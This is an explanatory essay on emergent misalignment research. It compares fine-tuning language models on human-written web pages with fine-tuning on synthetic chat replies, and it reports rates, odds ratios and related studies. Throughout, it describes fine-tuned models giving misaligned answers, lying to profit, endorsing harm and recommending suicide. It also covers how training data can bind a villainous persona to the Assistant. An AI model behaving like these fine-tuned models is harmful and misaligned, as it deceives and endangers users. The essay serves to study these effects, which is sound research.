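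Most of the people who wrote these pages were probably not villains. Some were fans listing a tyrant's crimes, and the pages about domination include first-person accounts of abuse, presumably by its victims. The features therefore seem to respond to a character or manner in the text, whoever wrote it. If models learn malice from pages like these, much of it comes from text written by fans, bloggers and survivors.

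The ranking doesn't prove that these pages taught the models anything. The developers haven't published their pretraining data, so Dolma 3 is a stand-in for it, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it. To check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the top thousand pages for each of its features. The feature became more active in 21 of the 23 cases, and in eight of them it was among the 200 features whose activity rose most.

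### Pages against machine-written replies

For the main test, Vetter and colleagues turned pages into training examples for three of the features, one each from Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama:

1. They took the top 50,000 pages for the feature and filtered them, using a language model to score each page's quality and how far it promoted harmful behaviour.
2. Llama wrote a question that each remaining page could plausibly answer.
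3. GPT-4o-mini scored how well each page would serve as an assistant's answer to its question, and the researchers kept the best 1,000 pairs.
4. For the human-written version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, bylines and other web clutter, with instructions to keep the content, tone and voice. For the synthetic version, it wrote a new question and answer based on the page.

They also made both versions from randomly chosen pages. The table shows the results for the two Gemma models with 1,000 examples and the highest learning rate. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model.

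| Training data | Gemma 2, misaligned | Gemma 2, incoherent | Gemma 3, misaligned | Gemma 3, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages, chosen by feature | 2.29% | 73% | 4.58% | 32% |
| Human-written pages, chosen at random | 3.75% | 66% | 1.67% | 37% |
| Synthetic pairs from pages chosen by feature | 6.25% | 16% | 10.42% | 10% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.75% | 9% | 3.96% | 9% |

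The 4.58% is the highest rate that the chosen human-written pages produced in any model or setting. Llama never exceeded 1.67% on them, and up to 83% of its answers were incoherent. The synthetic pairs made from Gemma 3's pages also worked on Gemma 2, which reached 10.83% with only 5% of answers incoherent when trained at a middle learning rate.

In Gemma 3, the difference between human-written and synthetic text depends heavily on how strongly the researchers trained the model. At the lowest learning rate, it gave misaligned answers 2.5% of the time after training on the human-written pages and 2.1% after the synthetic pairs. The synthetic pairs led to more misaligned answers only with stronger training, which also raised the share of incoherent answers after the human-written pages from 20% to 32%. In Gemma 2, the synthetic pairs led to more misaligned answers even at the lowest learning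 rate, 2.1% compared with 0.4%.

An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so the table may also understate the effect of the human-written pages. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after the chosen pages and 7% after the synthetic pairs made from them. But 11% were misaligned after random human-written pages, so the villains in the chosen pages can't explain the 9%.

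To test whether the choice of pages mattered for the synthetic pairs, Vetter and colleagues compared odds. After training on pairs from the chosen pages, Gemma 3 gave 25 misaligned answers and 215 others at the highest learning rate. After pairs from random pages, it gave 19 misaligned answers and 461 others. Dividing 25/215 by 19/461 gives an odds ratio of 2.82. The same calculation gives between 1.71 and 2.53 for the other three combinations of model and learning rate. They pooled the four by taking a weighted average,

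$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{OR}_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{b_k\, c_k}{n_k}$$

where $\mathrm{OR}_k$ is the odds ratio in comparison $k$, $b_k$ is the number of answers after the chosen pages that were not misaligned, $c_k$ is the number after random pages that were, and $n_k$ is the total number of answers. The result is 2.32, so the odds of a misaligned answer were a little more than twice as high with the chosen pages. Because such answers are rare, the rate also roughly doubled, from 2.3% to 5.2%.

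The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.53 to 3.51, but Vetter and colleagues warn that it is too narrow because it treats every answer as independent. The answers came from repeated sampling of eight questions, with one training run per setting. The chosen pages, unlike the random ones, had also passed through a filter that scored them for harmfulness. The result therefore shows that harmful subject matter has some effect, but not that the features are especially good at finding it.

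Vetter and colleagues conclude that the chosen content contributes more to the effect than the format and machine phrasing do. That is true for Gemma 3, where random pages account for about 4 of the 10.4 percentage points, but not for Gemma 2, where they account for 3.75 of 6.25. The instructions for writing the synthetic pairs may partly explain the effect of random pages, since they barred GPT-4o-mini from softening anything or adding warnings, whatever the page was about.

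### Why the pages fail

The simplest explanation is that a web page is too unlike a chat reply. When Vetter and colleagues used the unedited pages as answers to "Tell me about this", the models often produced text that looked like a web page. Other work also finds that training on answers in an unfamiliar style harms models. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), a model learned answers more easily and forgot less when they were rewritten towards its own style. *InstructReplay* (2026) taught models new facts while also training them on ordinary assistant answers to preserve their general abilities. Accuracy on a maths test fell by 0.2 points when those answers were the model's own and by 4.3 when they came from a dataset in a different style.

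This accounts for the incoherence, but it doesn't show that the same pages in a more familiar style would have made the models malicious. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal edits, many of them hard to notice, to four human-written datasets. Models trained on the edited versions were more coherent and less misaligned, but these datasets weren't about villains.

Li and colleagues had found that harm spreads most to prompts that resemble the training data. They then tested format directly by changing the form of machine-written datasets while trying to keep the content. They turned bad medical advice about giving blood into a function that checks whether a donor is eligible, and a chat answer about liking out-of-tune recorder solos into a function called `preferred_music_style()` that returns the same sentence. They also turned insecure code into advice about code. The misalignment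 rate fell in every model and dataset they tested, by an average of 52.5%, so a rate of 20% would typically drop to about 9.5%.

Li and colleagues conclude that data in the form of advice works better because it is closer to the test questions. But they also report that rewriting the insecure-code dataset as advice weakened its effect, even though this brought it closer to the test questions. The rewriting may have changed the content. In their example, the original code hides a flaw in a pattern that checks web addresses, while the advice version mentions the flaw and calls fixing it "unnecessary fussiness", which is careless but not deceptive.

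The format also affected what changed inside the model. In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment direction from medical advice had a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the one from odd tastes expressed in chat, 0.46 with the one from medical code, and −0.12 with the one from odd tastes written as code. The directions were therefore closer for two datasets about different subjects in a similar format than for two about the same subject in different formats.

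A second explanation for Vetter and colleagues' result is that something in machine-written phrasing causes the effect. Their data can't rule this out, because GPT-4o-mini wrote every synthetic answer. But GPT-4o-mini had also edited the human-written pages, so some machine phrasing was evidently not enough to produce the effect. In Li and colleagues' datasets, the effect varied by about half between formats, even though every format was machine-written.

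Vetter and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning binds a character from pretraining to the Assistant instead of creating a new one. If so, training text can teach the model who the Assistant is only if the Assistant could have said it. A version of the mixture formula shows how this could work. Suppose the text in the assistant's turn could come from an ordinary Assistant, a villainous Assistant or a pasted web page. The numbers are invented.

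| Source of the text | Share at first | Relative chance of a blog post about a tyrant | Share after the post | Relative chance of a harmful chat reply | Share after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Assistant | 98% | 1 | 16% | 1 | 66% |
| Villainous Assistant | 1% | 5 | 1% | 50 | 34% |
| Pasted web page | 1% | 500 | 83% | 1 | 1% |

The blog post is more probable if the Assistant is villainous than if it is ordinary, but it is most probable if the text is a pasted web page. Training on it therefore raises the probability the model gives to pasted pages and leaves the probability of a villainous Assistant unchanged. The harmful reply is very unlikely to be a pasted page, so it is evidence about the Assistant.

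This fits the incoherence, the web-like output, and Nadaf's finding that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased misalignment. Bad advice about medicine alone might suggest only a bad doctor, while bad advice about medicine, money and sport suggests that the Assistant itself is bad. A supporter of the text-statistics explanation could reply that varied data resembles more of the test questions.

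### Other human-written data

Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human-written data caused emergent misalignment. Before them, Wang and colleagues had made the most direct attempt to cause it this way. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code, about 5,000 poor answers to maths questions and about 1,900 general questions and answers that were broken or violated OpenAI's content policy. The last two sets are real human answers to questions, so they fit a chat format better than a blog post would.

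Some of the resulting models had moderate or high misalignment scores, but models with higher scores also tended to be more incoherent. When the researchers excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, fewer than 1% of the remaining models' answers were misaligned, whichever dataset was used. The flawed datasets produced only slightly worse results than the sound ones, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was barely active. Training GPT-4o on even harmless Python functions could make its answers a little strange. When asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, one model trained this way suggested putting up a sign and then urinating on the grass every morning "to assert dominance".

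Wang and colleagues also found that wrong maths answers written by GPT-4o did cause broad misalignment. The people who gave poor maths answers were presumably trying to get them right, while the researchers had told GPT-4o to answer incorrectly. On the speaker view, only the deliberate errors are evidence of bad character. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on a speaker. It trained Qwen3.6-27B on answers at five levels of wrongness in four subjects, and found that misalignment rose with how strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, with correlations above 0.8 on the usual questions. Honest human mistakes may be easier for a model to believe. However, Wang and colleagues found that subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

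Human-written text had a larger effect on a version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request. Before training on this text, about 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, mostly recommendations of suicide, insults and reckless instructions. Training on human-written datasets, including harmless ones, raised this rate as much as threefold, while the model stayed coherent. The misaligned answers were still of the same few kinds, so the text seems to have strengthened habits the Assistant already had.

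The best evidence that machine phrasing isn't necessary comes from psychology questionnaires. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on questionnaire items that measure narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). Each answer was a fixed sentence saying that the assistant strongly agreed or strongly disagreed, whichever gave the higher score. The researchers reworded some items so that half the answers expressed agreement and the models couldn't succeed just by agreeing.

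Training on only 36 items about Machiavellianism changed the models considerably. They endorsed harm 54% of the time in moral dilemmas where even the consequences didn't justify it, up from 22% before training. Models trained on 40 items about narcissism told an average of 1.6 lies in three chances to profit by lying, up from 1.0. Training on one trait also brought out others. In a separate questionnaire, every version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it had learned.

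Machine phrasing can have very little effect when the sentence is fixed. The result supports the binding explanation, because the Assistant describes its own character in each example. But the test answers were numbers or choices, much like the training, so they don't show whether the models would suggest robbing a bank to someone who says they are bored.

Raw human-written text has also changed questionnaire scores. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued pretraining four chat models on tweets, then gave them brief assistant training. They compared short, popular tweets with long ones that nobody had liked or shared. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, scored out of 100.

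| Measure | Before training | Long, ignored tweets | Short, popular tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Accuracy on hard science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |

This result comes closest to showing that a community's text can give an assistant a worse character. The tweets weren't in the assistant's turn, so the result is a problem for any strict version of the binding explanation. But the psychopathy score rose sharply even with the long, unpopular tweets, and the model's reasoning got worse at the same time. A model that misreads more multiple-choice questions may pick nastier answers even if its character hasn't become worse. The scores are also erratic. When Xing and colleagues defined junk by its content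 instead, a model trained on 80% junk scored 9.3 for psychopathy, while one trained on none scored 25.8.

### Supplying a character and installing it

A community's text can therefore teach a model about a character without being enough to give the Assistant that character. Pretraining on contest write-ups may teach a model what contest players are like, but Vetter and colleagues' evidence suggests that putting the same write-ups in the assistant's turn would be more likely to produce garbled write-ups than an Assistant with a contest player's habits. A developer might change the Assistant more by having a model turn the write-ups into tidy questions and answers, even though this looks like harmless cleaning.

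This explains why synthetic replies are so efficient, but it helps the selection view less than it might seem to, because a supporter can excuse any failure by saying that the Assistant wouldn't have said the training text. Supporters need to predict which replies will work. For example, a model could write two sets of chat replies containing the same cruel advice, one giving it as the Assistant's own and the other attributing it to a character in a story. The two sets should do similar damage if chat format or machine phrasing matters most, but the story set should do much less if training binds a character to the Assistant.

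Nobody has yet published the most obvious missing test, in which people write deliberately harmful replies to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues used human answers, but most were mistaken or broken rather than malicious. The malicious content that Vetter and colleagues used came from pages that weren't written as answers. If malicious people's replies gave an assistant a new character as effectively as GPT-4o-mini's do, machine phrasing would not be necessary for the effect.

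Vetter and colleagues suggest removing pages like those they found from pretraining data. The model might then learn less of a villainous character for fine-tuning to bring out, but they couldn't afford to test this. The highest-scoring pages include victims' accounts of abuse, so a filter based on these features would also remove some text from which a model could learn to recognise abuse and help people escape it.
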